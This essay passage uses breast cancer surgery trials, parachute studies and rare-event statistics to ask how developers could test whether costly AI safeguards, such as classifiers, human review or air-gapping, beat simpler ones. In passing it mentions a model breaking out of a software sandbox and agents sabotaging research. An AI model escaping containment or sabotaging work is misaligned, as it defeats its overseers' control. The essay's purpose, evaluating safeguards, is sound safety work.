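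These failures fit a pattern that took decades to see. The Trialists' Group examined comparisons, covering 25,000 women, in which one treatment was much better than the other at preventing local recurrence. Within five years, 7% of women given the better treatment had a local recurrence, compared with 26% of those given the other. After 15 years, 44.6% and 49.5% had died of breast cancer, which is about one death avoided for every four local recurrences avoided. Most of these comparisons tested radiation rather than larger operations, but the result means that some cancer left behind in the chest or armpit goes on to kill. Halsted was partly right about that, and the strictest form of Fisher's theory was wrong.

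The same ratio explains why a radical mastectomy could reduce local recurrence without a visible effect on survival. If it prevented four more recurrences per hundred women than a modified operation, it would save about one more life per hundred over 15 years, which is too small a difference for a trial of 311 women to detect.

### The dates

Surveys in *Surgery for Breast Cancer* show that surgeons' practice changed during the 1970s. The next table lists the survey results alongside the trial results available at the time.

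| Year | Trial results | Surgeons' practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Copenhagen and Cambridge reported; B-04 begins | New Jersey: 83% of surgeons prefer radical, 15% modified |
| 1972 | Guy's Hospital | United States: 45% of new patients have radical, 26% modified |
| 1974 | First findings from B-04 | Pennsylvania: fewer than half of operations are radical |
| 1977 | First full report of B-04 | New Jersey: 37% of surgeons prefer radical, 60% modified |
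| 1981 | Manchester | New Jersey: an estimated 15% prefer radical |
| Late 1980s | Alabama, at ten years | |

The New Jersey surveys recorded surgeons' preferences, while the 1972 figures, from an American College of Surgeons review of 15,132 patients, recorded the operations surgeons performed. This, along with any difference between New Jersey and the rest of the country, may partly explain the gap between 83% and 45% in figures only a year apart. Only the New Jersey figures can be compared with one another over time.

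The Manchester and Alabama results came too late to cause the change. By the spring of 1976 even researchers had moved to the modified radical mastectomy. Crile reported that the National Cancer Institute had authorised Fisher to compare removal of part of the breast with mastectomy, and this new trial, B-06, used the modified operation. Crile argued that the institute could not have allowed the trial if there had been any evidence that the smaller operation would lower survival. But approval of a trial shows only that its sponsors were uncertain, and no one had yet published a randomised comparison showing that the modified operation itself was as good as the radical.

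B-04 is a more plausible cause, but it can't explain how the change began. A quarter of American patients were already having the modified operation in 1972, before Fisher had any results to report. Some surgeons may have relied on the non-randomised records of Patey, Crile and others. Randomised results alone had not been enough to persuade American surgeons, since most of those in New Jersey still preferred the radical operation in 1971, years after the first results from the Copenhagen trial.

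Fisher's first findings reached the public in the autumn of 1974, at a meeting so crowded that some of the audience watched on closed-circuit television. According to The Cancer Newsletter's *Radical Mastectomy Unnecessary, L-PAM Increases Survival, Report Says* (1974), an official named Berlin had said that spring that the studies needed at least another year before the findings received public attention. But the findings were already circulating widely, and the National Cancer Institute decided it had to issue an official report. Then Betty Ford, the wife of the American president, fell ill with breast cancer, which ended any chance of keeping the discussion within the profession. Some doctors feared that public pressure would force the findings into practice too early.

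They had reason to worry, because no woman had been in the trial for much more than three years. The Trialists' Group later found that even treatments with a real effect on breast cancer deaths show almost none in the first two or three years, so the 1974 findings would probably have looked much the same if total mastectomy had been somewhat worse. The Cancer Letter's *L-PAM, Less Than Radical Surgery Results Holding Up* reports that Fisher told a committee a year later that the results were holding up. They continued to do so, but a surgeon who gave up the radical operation in 1974 because of B-04 was taking a risk.

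In the surveys, nearly all the surgeons who changed operations chose the modified one, which a follower of Halsted could accept easily because it still removed the nodes. In New Jersey, only 2% preferred something other than the radical or modified operation in 1971, and 3% in 1977. If B-04 alone had persuaded surgeons, many would probably have taken up total mastectomy, the operation it tested.

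Surgeons had another good reason to keep removing the nodes. At the same 1974 meeting, Fisher's group announced encouraging results with L-PAM, a drug given after surgery to women with cancer in their nodes. A surgeon who left the nodes in place would not know which patients needed it. The new theory that cancer spread early through the bloodstream therefore made removing the chest muscle seem pointless, but made it more useful to know whether the nodes contained cancer.

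Patients also pushed for change. Testing Treatments' *Mutilating surgery* attributes the challenge to radical surgery to both patients and doctors, and *Progress in Local Treatment of Breast Cancer* names the feminist politics of the time as one of Fisher's motives for running B-04. A handful of surveys can't show how much each of these causes contributed. The trial may have contributed too, since its first findings appeared in the middle of the largest recorded fall in New Jersey, between 1971 and 1977.

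 The trial probably sped up a change that had begun without it.

So the history is weak evidence that professionals need a trial before they will abandon a burdensome procedure. Many surgeons abandoned the radical mastectomy early, on evidence that could have misled them, and only the later trials could show that the change had not harmed their patients. Other surgeons kept performing it despite the trials, including some in Japan who were still doing so in 2003, according to Testing Treatments.

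### Surgeons who would not take part

B-04 was "anathema to many surgeons", in the words of a National Cancer Institute history. The historian Barron Lerner writes in The Atlantic's *Bernard Fisher's Battle Against the Radical Mastectomy* (2013) that most other breast surgeons wanted nothing to do with Fisher's trials. Some accused him and Crile of potentially "murdering" the women who would have smaller operations. A woman who joined also had to accept not knowing beforehand which operation she would have.

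Fisher drew his 1,665 patients from 34 institutions in the United States and Canada over about three years. The surgeons who took part were presumably more open to smaller operations than those who refused. This doesn't bias the comparison, because chance still decided which operation each woman had, but other surgeons with other patients might have had different results.

The refusals were also self-defeating. Surgeons who were sure that the radical operation saved lives had the most to gain from a large trial, because only a large trial could prove this to colleagues who were already giving up the operation.

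### The falsified records

In 1994 the press reported that a surgeon in Fisher's research network, the NSABP, had falsified data on 99 cases. Neither Fisher nor the National Cancer Institute had told the public. Women who had chosen smaller operations because of Fisher's research were furious, and the institute and the University of Pittsburgh removed him as head of the network.

False records that don't favour either treatment can hide a real difference between them, as careless reviewing can. To check for this, one can remove the suspect cases and see whether a difference appears. Fisher and his colleagues were already doing this when the story broke, and The Atlantic reports that their conclusions did not change. The federal Office of Research Integrity cleared Fisher in 1997, and he returned to his post.

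The small number of cases makes this believable. B-06, the trial of removing only part of the breast, had about 2,100 women, so the 99 cases would have been less than 5% of them even if all had come from that trial. The Milan trial, which was independent of the NSABP, had also reached the same result, and *Effects of radiotherapy and surgery in early breast cancer* found no significant difference in ten-year survival among 4,891 women in trials comparing mastectomy with breast-conserving surgery plus radiation. The damage was mostly to trust, and telling patients promptly would have avoided much of it.

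### A trial designed to show that less is enough

Surgeons have since questioned armpit surgery itself. Many now remove only the sentinel nodes, the first ones that fluid from the tumour reaches. In one trial of women with cancer in their sentinel nodes, surgeons removed a median of 17 nodes from one group and 2 from the other. After ten years, cancer had returned in the nodes of 0.5% of the first group and 1.5% of the second, a difference that was not statistically significant.

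The INSEMA trial in Germany and Austria, whose main results appeared in December 2024, tested whether some women could avoid armpit surgery. It assigned 5,502 women with clear nodes and fairly small tumours to sentinel node removal or to no armpit surgery. All were due to have breast-conserving surgery and radiation. Unlike Fisher, the researchers set a non-inferiority margin in advance. The margin was a hazard ratio of 1.271 for death or any new or returning invasive cancer, equivalent to a fall from 88% to 85% in the share of women alive and free of invasive cancer after five years.

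The result was 91.9% without armpit surgery and 91.7% with it. The hazard ratio was 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.14, so the simpler treatment met the trial's standard. At the upper end of that interval, about one more woman in a hundred would be worse off after five years without the surgery.

B-04 would have had mixed results against the same margin. The upper limits of its three intervals were 1.23, 1.27 and 1.28, so the first comparison would have passed clearly, the second would have passed narrowly, and the third would have failed. The margin would also have been far too generous for B-04's patients, who were much more likely to die. Among women with a ten-year survival of 57%, a hazard ratio of 1.271 means about 8 extra deaths per hundred.

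INSEMA's main analysis included only the 4,858 women who received their assigned treatment. This guards against a false finding of non-inferiority when women switch treatments, but it also drops 12% of the patients after random assignment, a milder form of the problem in Copenhagen. Median follow-up was about six years, too short to rule out a later difference in deaths. Cancer returned in the armpit in 1.0% of the women who had no armpit surgery and 0.3% of those who did. If every four such recurrences lead to one death, as in the older trials, the extra recurrences would cause about two deaths per thousand women over 15 years.

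## When does a treatment or a safeguard need a randomised trial at all?

Doctors give insulin for diabetes and stitch large wounds without evidence from a randomised trial, and nobody seriously thinks they should wait for one. The radical mastectomy did need a trial, because its extra benefit over simpler surgery was modest at best, patients' outcomes varied for many other reasons, surgeons chose the operation partly according to how ill the patient was, and the operation harmed the women who had it.

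A modest benefit is hard to notice in everyday practice because differences between patients can easily hide it. The pooled trials found no significant difference in survival, so any advantage of the larger operations was probably no more than a few lives per hundred women. Among Halsted's own patients, by contrast, three-year survival varied by up to 75 percentage points depending on how far the cancer had spread.

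This variation mattered more because it affected the two operations unequally. Surgeons such as Haagensen selected their patients, and a surgeon who turns away the worst cases will have good results with almost any operation.

The other premises explain why surgeons couldn't learn the answer from their own records. They needed the answer because the radical operation harmed women more than a smaller one did. If it hadn't, surgeons could reasonably have kept performing it just in case.

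So all four premises held for the radical mastectomy, at least when the outcome was survival. They do not hold for every treatment.

### Parachutes and the size of an effect

*Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge* (Smith and Pell, 2003) reports a search of medical databases for randomised trials of parachutes, which found none. It jokingly suggests that the "most radical protagonists" of evidence-based medicine should take part in one, but its serious point is that some effects are too large to doubt. Nearly everyone who falls from an aircraft without a parachute dies. With one, about 1.1 jumpers in 100,000 die, according to an estimate quoted in *Most medical practices are not parachutes* (Hayes, Kaestner and colleagues, 2018). The death rate is about 90,000 times lower, and no difference between the people who wear parachutes and the people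 who don't could explain that.

In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) proposed a rule of thumb for judging when a treatment's effect is so large compared with the condition's natural course that a trial is unnecessary. They divide the rate of an outcome with the treatment by the rate without it, or the other way round if the treatment prevents the outcome. They consider the effect very likely to be real if this ratio is above 10 and chance alone would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time. A confounding factor would usually need implausibly strong links to both the treatment and the outcome to create a ratio that large.

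One of their examples is a child with a plastic bead stuck in one nostril. The mother closes the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes out within ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put for 720 periods of ten seconds. Glasziou and colleagues count half a success in those two hours, to avoid dividing by zero:

$$\text{rate ratio} = \frac{1/1}{0.5/720} = 1440$$

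The researchers also looked for a series of cases, because people are more likely to report a success than a failure. They found one in which the technique had worked for 15 of 19 children, and thought this was enough to recommend it without a trial.

The calculation works because a stuck bead tends to stay stuck. Most people at risk of a stroke, by contrast, will not have one in a given month whatever their doctor does. AI security incidents are like strokes in this respect, so if a project with a safeguard has no incident, nobody can tell from that project alone whether the safeguard prevented one.

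A surgeon applying this rule to Halsted's figures in the 1890s might have accepted that the operation prevented local recurrence, but could not have concluded that it saved lives. The European surgeons' local recurrence rates were about 10 to 14 times Halsted's, or less than 4 times if nearby recurrences count as local. For deaths within three years, the ratio was between about 1 and 1.6.

Haagensen's comparison also falls far short of a tenfold difference. About 61% of patients died within ten years after a total mastectomy and 30% after a radical one, a ratio of about 2. *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (Worrall, 2002) quotes the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto, who argued that patient selection can easily produce a twofold difference but could not plausibly produce a tenfold one.

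Under this rule, a large effect can show that a costly safety procedure works, but it may not show that the procedure works better than a simpler one. Surgeons treat severe heartburn by wrapping part of the stomach around the gullet. In one series, 95% of patients had abnormal test results before this operation and 5% afterwards, a ratio of about 20. Glasziou and colleagues conclude that the operation obviously works, but that only randomised trials can show whether it works better than drugs or other operations.

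The same would be true of two AI filters. Suppose 1% of attacks get past a cheap filter and 0.5% get past an expensive one. Compared with no filter, they cut the number of attacks that get through by factors of 100 and 200, so nobody needs a trial to show that either works. But the expensive filter improves on the cheap one only by a factor of 2, and a developer deciding whether to pay for it needs to know that difference.

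### Thirty-five supposed parachutes

Doctors who believe in a treatment often overestimate how obvious its benefit is. Hayes and colleagues went through 822 articles that cited Smith and Pell and found 35 that likened a particular medical practice to a parachute. They then looked for randomised trials of each practice.

| Outcome of the search | Practices |
|---|---|
| Trials supported the practice | 6 |
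| Trials gave mixed results | 5 |
| Trials refuted the claim | 5 |
| Trials halted for lack of participants | 2 |
| Trials counted as ongoing | 4 |
| No trial found | 13 |

Only 6 of the 16 practices with published results had clear support. The number of separate practices is slightly smaller, because two articles made the same refuted claim about kidney arteries and two made the same claim about training staff on simulators.

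Even most of the successes had much smaller benefits than a parachute. Hayes and colleagues could calculate the size of the benefit for five of them, and four roughly halved the rate of a bad outcome or doubled the rate of a good one. The exception was in vitro fertilisation, which raised the rate of live births from 1% to 29% in one trial.

These figures probably make doctors look more overconfident than they are. The treatments that most obviously work are the least likely to have a trial, because few doctors would agree to withhold them at random. The 13 untested practices include one such treatment, surgery for a blood clot pressing on the brain. People also tend to cite the parachute paper when someone has questioned a treatment they favour. But the study shows that a doctor's certainty is a poor guide to whether a trial is needed.

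Very large effects on survival are extremely rare in medicine. Los Angeles Times' *Striking study results, little reliability* (2012) describes an analysis of 228,220 trials in which very large effects mostly shrank when other researchers repeated the work. According to Medical Xpress' *Most large treatment effects of medical interventions come from small studies* (2012), the only treatment in the database with a large effect on mortality and no major concerns about the evidence was extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) for newborns with severe respiratory failure. In ECMO, a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body.

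ECMO is also the main example in Worrall's case against insisting on trials. Hospital records showed that more than 80% of babies with one such condition had died under conventional treatment. When doctors in Michigan used ECMO instead, fewer than 20% died. The doctors were already confident that ECMO worked, but they ran a randomised trial because they expected colleagues to dismiss any other evidence. Their design made each new baby more likely to receive whichever treatment had been doing better. All eleven babies who received ECMO lived, and the one who received conventional treatment died.

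Critics did not accept a comparison in which only one baby had received conventional treatment, so a second trial followed. All nine babies given ECMO survived, compared with six of the ten given conventional treatment. Worrall argues that the hospital records were already good enough evidence for ECMO. If he is right, the second trial was hard to justify ethically.

He was right that ECMO worked, but its benefit seems to have been smaller than the records suggested. In a later British trial of 185 babies, 68% survived with ECMO and 41% with conventional care, according to Clinica's *UK trial confirms validity of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO)*. Death was almost twice as common without ECMO in the trial, but more than four times as common in the records. The British babies may have been less ill to begin with, and conventional care may have improved since the older records,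 both of which are typical problems with historical controls.

A doctor treating a dying baby may need to know only whether a treatment helps or harms, but a developer deciding whether a safeguard is worth a fifth of its computing power also needs to know how much the safeguard helps.

### What chance balances

Worrall also questions whether random assignment deserves its special status. Any single random assignment can leave a factor unbalanced between the groups, and he argues that because indefinitely many factors might affect the outcome, the chance that at least one is unbalanced could be high.

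An economist and a philosopher, Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, express the point as an equation:

$$\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y}_0 = \bar{\beta} + (S_1 - S_0)$$

The left side is the difference in average outcome between the treated and untreated groups. On the right, $\bar{\beta}$ is the average effect of the treatment on those who received it, and $S_1$ and $S_0$ are the combined effects of everything else in each group. Random assignment makes $S_1 - S_0$ zero on average over many imaginary repetitions of the trial, but it may not be zero in the trial that researchers actually run.

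Worrall is right that randomisation is unlikely to balance every individual factor when there are many. In a trial with 1,000 AI projects in each group and 100 independent, unrecorded traits, each present in half of the projects, the chance that at least one trait differs significantly between the groups is over 99%. But the statistician Senn (2012) replied in *Randomization, ratios and rationality* that researchers are interested in only one variable, the outcome. Larroulet Philippi (2022) argues similarly in *There Is Cause to Randomize* that the separate factors don't all need to balance, as long as their combined effect is about the same in both groups.

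Suppose 50 of the traits each raise the risk of an incident by half a percentage point and the other 50 lower it by the same amount. The imbalances would then mostly cancel out, and in 95% of draws all 100 traits together would shift the comparison by less than about 0.2 points. With incident rates of 5% and 6%, the confidence interval for a trial of this size extends 2 points either side of the estimate, which already allows for these chance imbalances.

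A single unrecorded trait with a very large effect could distort the comparison more. Researchers who know about such a trait should divide the projects by it, for example into those with internet access and those without, and then randomise within each group. Deaton and Cartwright argue that if researchers know enough to control the other causes directly, doing so is generally better than randomising. They are right, but a developer facing new attackers and new models every few months will rarely know enough.

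Worrall does accept one argument for randomisation, which he calls "cast-iron": it stops doctors from steering certain patients towards the treatment they favour. He thinks any other method of preventing this would do as well. Larroulet Philippi replies that a method can look harmless and still have a hidden link to the outcome. Economists once used people's quarter of birth to study how schooling affects wages, because it seemed to be connected with earnings only through schooling. About two decades later, other economists found another connection. A developer who assigned reviewers to every project started on a Monday could make the same kind of mistake, and drawing random numbers would be just as easy.

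Worrall cites two reviews from 2000 which found that well-designed non-randomised studies usually agreed with randomised trials. The breast cancer literature partly supports him. The comparisons by Harnett, Patey, and Wise and his colleagues were compatible with what the trials later found, but Haagensen's and Crile's were far off in opposite directions, and surgeons had no sure way to tell which comparisons to believe.

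Deaton and Cartwright think random assignment is also useful for persuading people who don't trust the experimenter's judgement. This seems especially relevant to AI companies, which often test their own safeguards and have a commercial interest in the result.

### A jump from a parked aircraft

*Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018) reports a randomised trial of parachutes by Robert Yeh of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues. They approached 92 aircraft passengers, of whom 23 agreed to jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack. Nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury, but they had jumped from stationary aircraft on the ground.

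The participants jumped from aircraft parked on the ground. ENTtoday reports that their average jump was from 0.6 metres, whereas the people who did not take part had been flying at an average of 9,146 metres. Enrolling 23,000 people would have given a much narrower confidence interval around zero, but still no information about jumps from an aircraft in flight.

Yeh and his colleagues explain in The BMJ's *We jumped from planes without parachutes (and lived to tell the tale)* that they support randomised trials and wanted to show how people misread them. If doctors are convinced that a treatment works, they may enrol only patients at low risk without it. The trial then finds little benefit, and someone applies the result to high-risk patients.

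This could easily happen in a trial of AI safeguards. Suppose a company randomises human review across its projects but lets managers exempt any project they consider too dangerous to go without it. The exemptions are sensible, and the comparison among the remaining projects is fair. But if most of the serious incidents would have come from the exempted projects, the trial will show almost no benefit from review.

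Even a trial that includes the right cases gives an average for those cases at that time. Deaton and Cartwright borrow Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that learns to expect food when the farmer arrives each morning, until one morning he wrings her neck. A randomised trial would have led her to the same conclusion, because it would not have shown her why the farmer fed her. Similarly, a filter that performs well against this year's attackers may fail against next year's, and a developer needs some idea of how the filter works to judge whether it will.

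### Halsted also had a mechanism

Cartwright (2021), in *Rigour versus the need for evidential diversity*, proposes a way to gain that understanding. Researchers set out each step by which a measure is supposed to produce its effect, what else must be in place, and what could interrupt the process. They then look for evidence on every step, using whichever method suits it. She argues that this predicts what will happen in one particular case, such as a single school or village, more directly than an average from a trial carried out elsewhere.

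Parachutes do well by this standard because an engineer can drop a weight, measure how much the canopy slows it, and compare its landing speed with the speed a human body can survive.

But Halsted had a mechanism too, and it seemed well supported. His theory of orderly spread explained why removing the nodes should cure the patient, and surgeons did find cancer in the nodes they removed. The theory's weak step was assuming that the cancer had not already spread by some other route, because no surgeon could check whether it had.

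Cartwright could fairly reply that one step in Halsted's causal argument was unsupported, and that her method would have exposed this. Perhaps it would have, if his followers had been willing to admit that the support was missing. A randomised trial, B-04, eventually tested the step and found that leaving the armpit nodes in place did not make distant disease more common. Trials and reasoning about mechanisms are therefore not always alternatives, since a well-chosen trial can test a step that no one can observe directly.

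Some of the refuted practices in Hayes and colleagues' study also had convincing mechanisms. Doctors used small tubes called stents to hold open narrowed kidney arteries, expecting to prevent heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. The arteries did need widening, but a trial found that stents did not prevent these events. A known mechanism can replace a trial only if someone has checked every step, including whether something else could cause the same harm.

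### When a trial is worth having

A randomised comparison of a costly measure with a simpler alternative is worth having under these conditions:

- The likely advantage of the costly measure is modest, with a rate ratio well below 10.
- Outcomes vary for reasons that nobody can fully record or control.
- The people who choose the measure do so partly according to the risk.
- The measure costs enough that the result could change someone's decision.
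- No one has been able to check every step of the mechanism.
- The trial can include the most dangerous cases and record enough outcomes to compare.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two safeguard classifiers, a complex one that inspects a model's internal activity and a simple one that only reads the conversation. Both probably stop most attacks, so the difference between them may be modest. Attackers keep changing their methods, and the developer would tend to use the complex classifier on the riskiest accounts, which would confound any comparison of the records. The complex classifier also takes computing power that could serve customers. Nobody can check in advance how every future attacker will try to evade it, but the developer can easily assign thousands of accounts at random. Only the last condition is in doubt, because there may be too few cases of serious harm to compare.

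Physically disconnecting a computer from the internet is much more like a parachute. If engineers unplug the network cable and remove the wireless hardware, a model running on that computer can't send anything over those connections. The engineers can confirm this in an afternoon by trying to send something themselves. A trial that randomly assigned half of the computers to stay connected would add nothing to that test.

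There are more steps between disconnecting a computer and preventing harm, though. Staff still have to move data and code on and off the computer, and a model's output could reach the internet on a portable drive, much as cancer could reach the liver without passing through the armpit. The simpler alternative is a software sandbox. OpenAI's experience shows that a model can break out of one, but a single escape doesn't show how often this happens. A randomised comparison could at least measure how much disconnection slows staff down and how often they get around it by carrying files to a connected machine.

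## How large must a trial be when the harm is rare?

Death was common in the breast cancer trials. In B-04, about 43% of the 1,079 women whose nodes had felt clear died within ten years, which gave Fisher more than 400 deaths to compare. The harms that AI safety procedures are meant to prevent are much rarer. A developer might run a million conversations in which nobody gets real help with building a weapon. If no harm occurs in either group of a trial, the trial can't show which safeguard is better.

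### About seventy cases

Researchers choose the size of a trial before it starts, using the rates of harm they expect. When the harm is rare and the two groups are the same size, each group needs approximately

$$n = \frac{7.84\,(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the rate of harm with the simpler alternative and $p_2$ the rate with the costly procedure. The 7.84 is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, and both values appear in standard tables such as the one in *Statistical primer*. The 1.96 means that if the procedures were equally good, only 5% of trials would find a significant difference. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning it will detect a real difference of the expected size four times in five. The sum $p_1 + p_2$ reflects how much the counts vary by chance. The difference is squared because chance error shrinks only with the square root of the group size, so a difference half as large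 takes about four times as many conversations or patients to detect.

For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 conversations and that the costly procedure halves, the formula gives

$$\frac{7.84 \times (0.001 + 0.0005)}{(0.001 - 0.0005)^2} \approx 47{,}000$$

When a one-in-a-million harm is also halved, it gives about 47 million per group. By contrast, *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* calculates that 433 patients per group are enough to distinguish a 10% rate of repeat surgery after a broken ankle from a 5% rate.

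| Harm with simpler alternative | Reduction from costly procedure | Needed per group | Expected cases in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Half | 433 | 65 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Half | 47,000 | 71 |
| 1 in 1,000 | One fifth | 353,000 | 635 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Half | 47 million | 71 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | One fifth | 353 million | 635 |

If the costly procedure halves the harm, the trial needs about 70 cases of harm, however rare the harm is. If the procedure prevents only a fifth, the trial needs about nine times as many. The smaller effect may be more realistic, because the trial compares the procedure with another safeguard rather than with no safeguard.

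Showing that the simpler alternative is good enough takes just as much data. If both procedures really allow one harm per 1,000 conversations, and the developer will accept up to 1.5 with the simpler one, a non-inferiority trial needs about 63,000 conversations per group.

### When nothing has gone wrong

Developers often have no cases of harm, only a record of tests in which nothing went wrong. Some surgeons were in the same position as keyhole surgery spread, and reported series of operations without a single death or complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, that if an event has not happened in $n$ tests or operations, the upper 95% limit for its true rate is about $3/n$. This "rule of three" works well when $n$ is above 30.

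The rule follows from the chance of seeing no events in $n$ trials, which is $(1-p)^n$ if the true rate is $p$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher rate, at least one event would occur more than 95% of the time.

A filter that stops all of 3,000 test attacks could still let through as many as one in 1,000. To lower that upper limit to one in a million, the developer would need three million tests without a failure. Even then, a service with a billion conversations a day could have 1,000 failures daily if every conversation were an attack of the kind tested.

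*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the rule of three to compare two interventions. If a developer tests an expensive safeguard 300 times and a cheap one 30,000 times, with no failures in either, the upper limits on their failure rates are 1% and 0.01%. The cheap safeguard looks a hundred times safer only because the developer could afford to test it more.

### Conversations, deployments and societies

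How hard it is to find 70 cases depends on what counts as one chance for the harm to happen.

Some harms are rare per conversation but common enough to matter across a large service. If a billion users each have one conversation a day, the 94 million conversations needed to study a one-in-a-million harm would take place in a little over two hours. Recognising the harm is harder. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 would produce about 9,400 false alarms alongside the 70 real cases. If researchers compared only the number of flags, the false alarms would raise the required size to about 6.3 billion conversations per group. If people read every flagged conversation and discarded the false alarms, the original 94 million conversations would be enough, as long as the detector missed few real cases.

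Other harms are rare per deployment. For example, an AI agent may sabotage the research it is working on only once over months of use. The millions of messages it sends in that time are not independent, so a trial must count deployments instead. If sabotage occurs in one deployment in 1,000 and a costly procedure halves that rate, a trial needs about 94,000 deployments to detect the difference. At 200 deployments a year across all developers, that would take 470 years.

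A few harms, such as a permanent loss of control over AI systems, could happen only once for a whole society, and no one can assign half of the world's societies to the simpler alternative. The harm would also spread between trial groups. If a model with a simpler filter helped someone start a pandemic, people who used the better-protected model would fall ill too. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety, because ten years without a catastrophe are compatible with a risk as high as 26% a year.

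### A million years of testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

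*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test for this kind of reliability. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, someone testing one copy would wait 1,141,550 years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

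Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a test without failures. Someone with no earlier evidence who has watched a program run for $t_0$ hours should put the chance of another $t$ hours without failure at

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. To conclude that it has a 50% chance of running another billion hours without failure, the tester must already have seen it run for a billion hours without failure.

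Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the wait enough. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, about 12 times as much testing made the average time to the next failure only 3.6 times as long. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find.

Engineers also hoped to combine several moderately reliable programs into one extremely reliable system. If three programs vote on each answer and each fails once in a million runs, two of them should fail together about three times in a trillion, provided their failures are independent. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Developers could make the same mistake with AI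 safeguards. Two classifiers that each miss one attack in 1,000 would jointly miss one in a million if their errors were independent. If a tenth of the attacks that one misses also get past the other, the pair will miss one in 10,000.

Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can show which of two ways of preventing faults works better when failures are fairly frequent, but that there is little reason to assume the same one will be better when failures are extremely rare. Their conclusion applies directly to costly safety procedures.

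AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers, which is that they can run many copies of a model at once. With a million copies, the wait for Butler and Finelli's single failure would fall to just over a year. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. Such tests still leave doubt about the simulation itself and about whether the program that marks the answers can recognise a failure.

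### What design and experience can add

Engineers don't rely on testing alone. They also inspect the design, and sometimes they can become fairly sure that a piece of software contains no dangerous fault at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, showed why this kind of confidence is so valuable. Let $q$ be the probability that the software has no dangerous fault, and $f$ the chance that it fails in any one use if it does have one. Then

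$$P(\text{no failure in } n \text{ uses}) = q + (1-q)(1-f)^n$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of uses grows, but the first does not change. If inspection justifies 99% confidence that the software has no dangerous fault, the chance that it never fails is at least 99%, whether it runs a thousand times or a billion.

Regulators also want some protection in case the inspectors are wrong. A successful type of aircraft may make hundreds of millions of flights but only about 1,000 test flights before approval. Rushby and colleagues argue that 1,000 can be enough for the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. Safe flights in those months support confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for self-driving cars, and the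 staged release of an AI model follows the same logic.

The design argument works poorly for language models, because nobody can inspect one and conclude that it has no dangerous faults. It works better for a small safeguard around the model, such as a rule that blocks an agent from contacting any address not on a list. Littlewood and Strigini recommended separate, simple safety mechanisms for this reason. They also recommended designing the surroundings so that no single program has to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let anyone assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A simpler safeguard may have an advantage besides lower cost, because engineers can check more of it.

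Past success with a method is weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini give $(n+1)/(n+2)$ as the chance that the next product succeeds after $n$ successes in $n$ attempts, for someone who starts with no opinion. After ten safe models in a row, an eleventh that resembles them still has about an 8% chance of being unsafe.

Engineers have developed a cautious way to combine prior evidence with tests, called conservative Bayesian inference. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then draws the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the method to a self-driving car that moves to a new setting. The assessor starts with 80% confidence in the car. After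 200 scenarios without a failure in the new setting, confidence rises to 84.4%, and adding 1,000 from the old setting raises it to about 89.9%. Further evidence from the old setting adds almost nothing, because the starting beliefs limit how high confidence can go.

When those beliefs are weak, more testing may not help. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if the tests may be related, a cautious assessor can become less confident as successes accumulate. Testing an AI model on thousands of similar prompts could have this problem, because a model that passes one will probably pass the rest.

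*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because pessimistic figures can distort later decisions. This seems right when choosing between two safeguards, since extra pessimism about the less-tested one could determine which one is chosen.

### Making rare harms easier to count

A trial can be much smaller if researchers run it on the accounts where the harm is most common. If the harm occurs in one in a million conversations and 1% of accounts produce 90% of the cases, the rate in those accounts is 90 in a million, and the trial needs about 520,000 conversations per group instead of 47 million. The developer has to identify the accounts beforehand, and the result may not apply to the other 99%.

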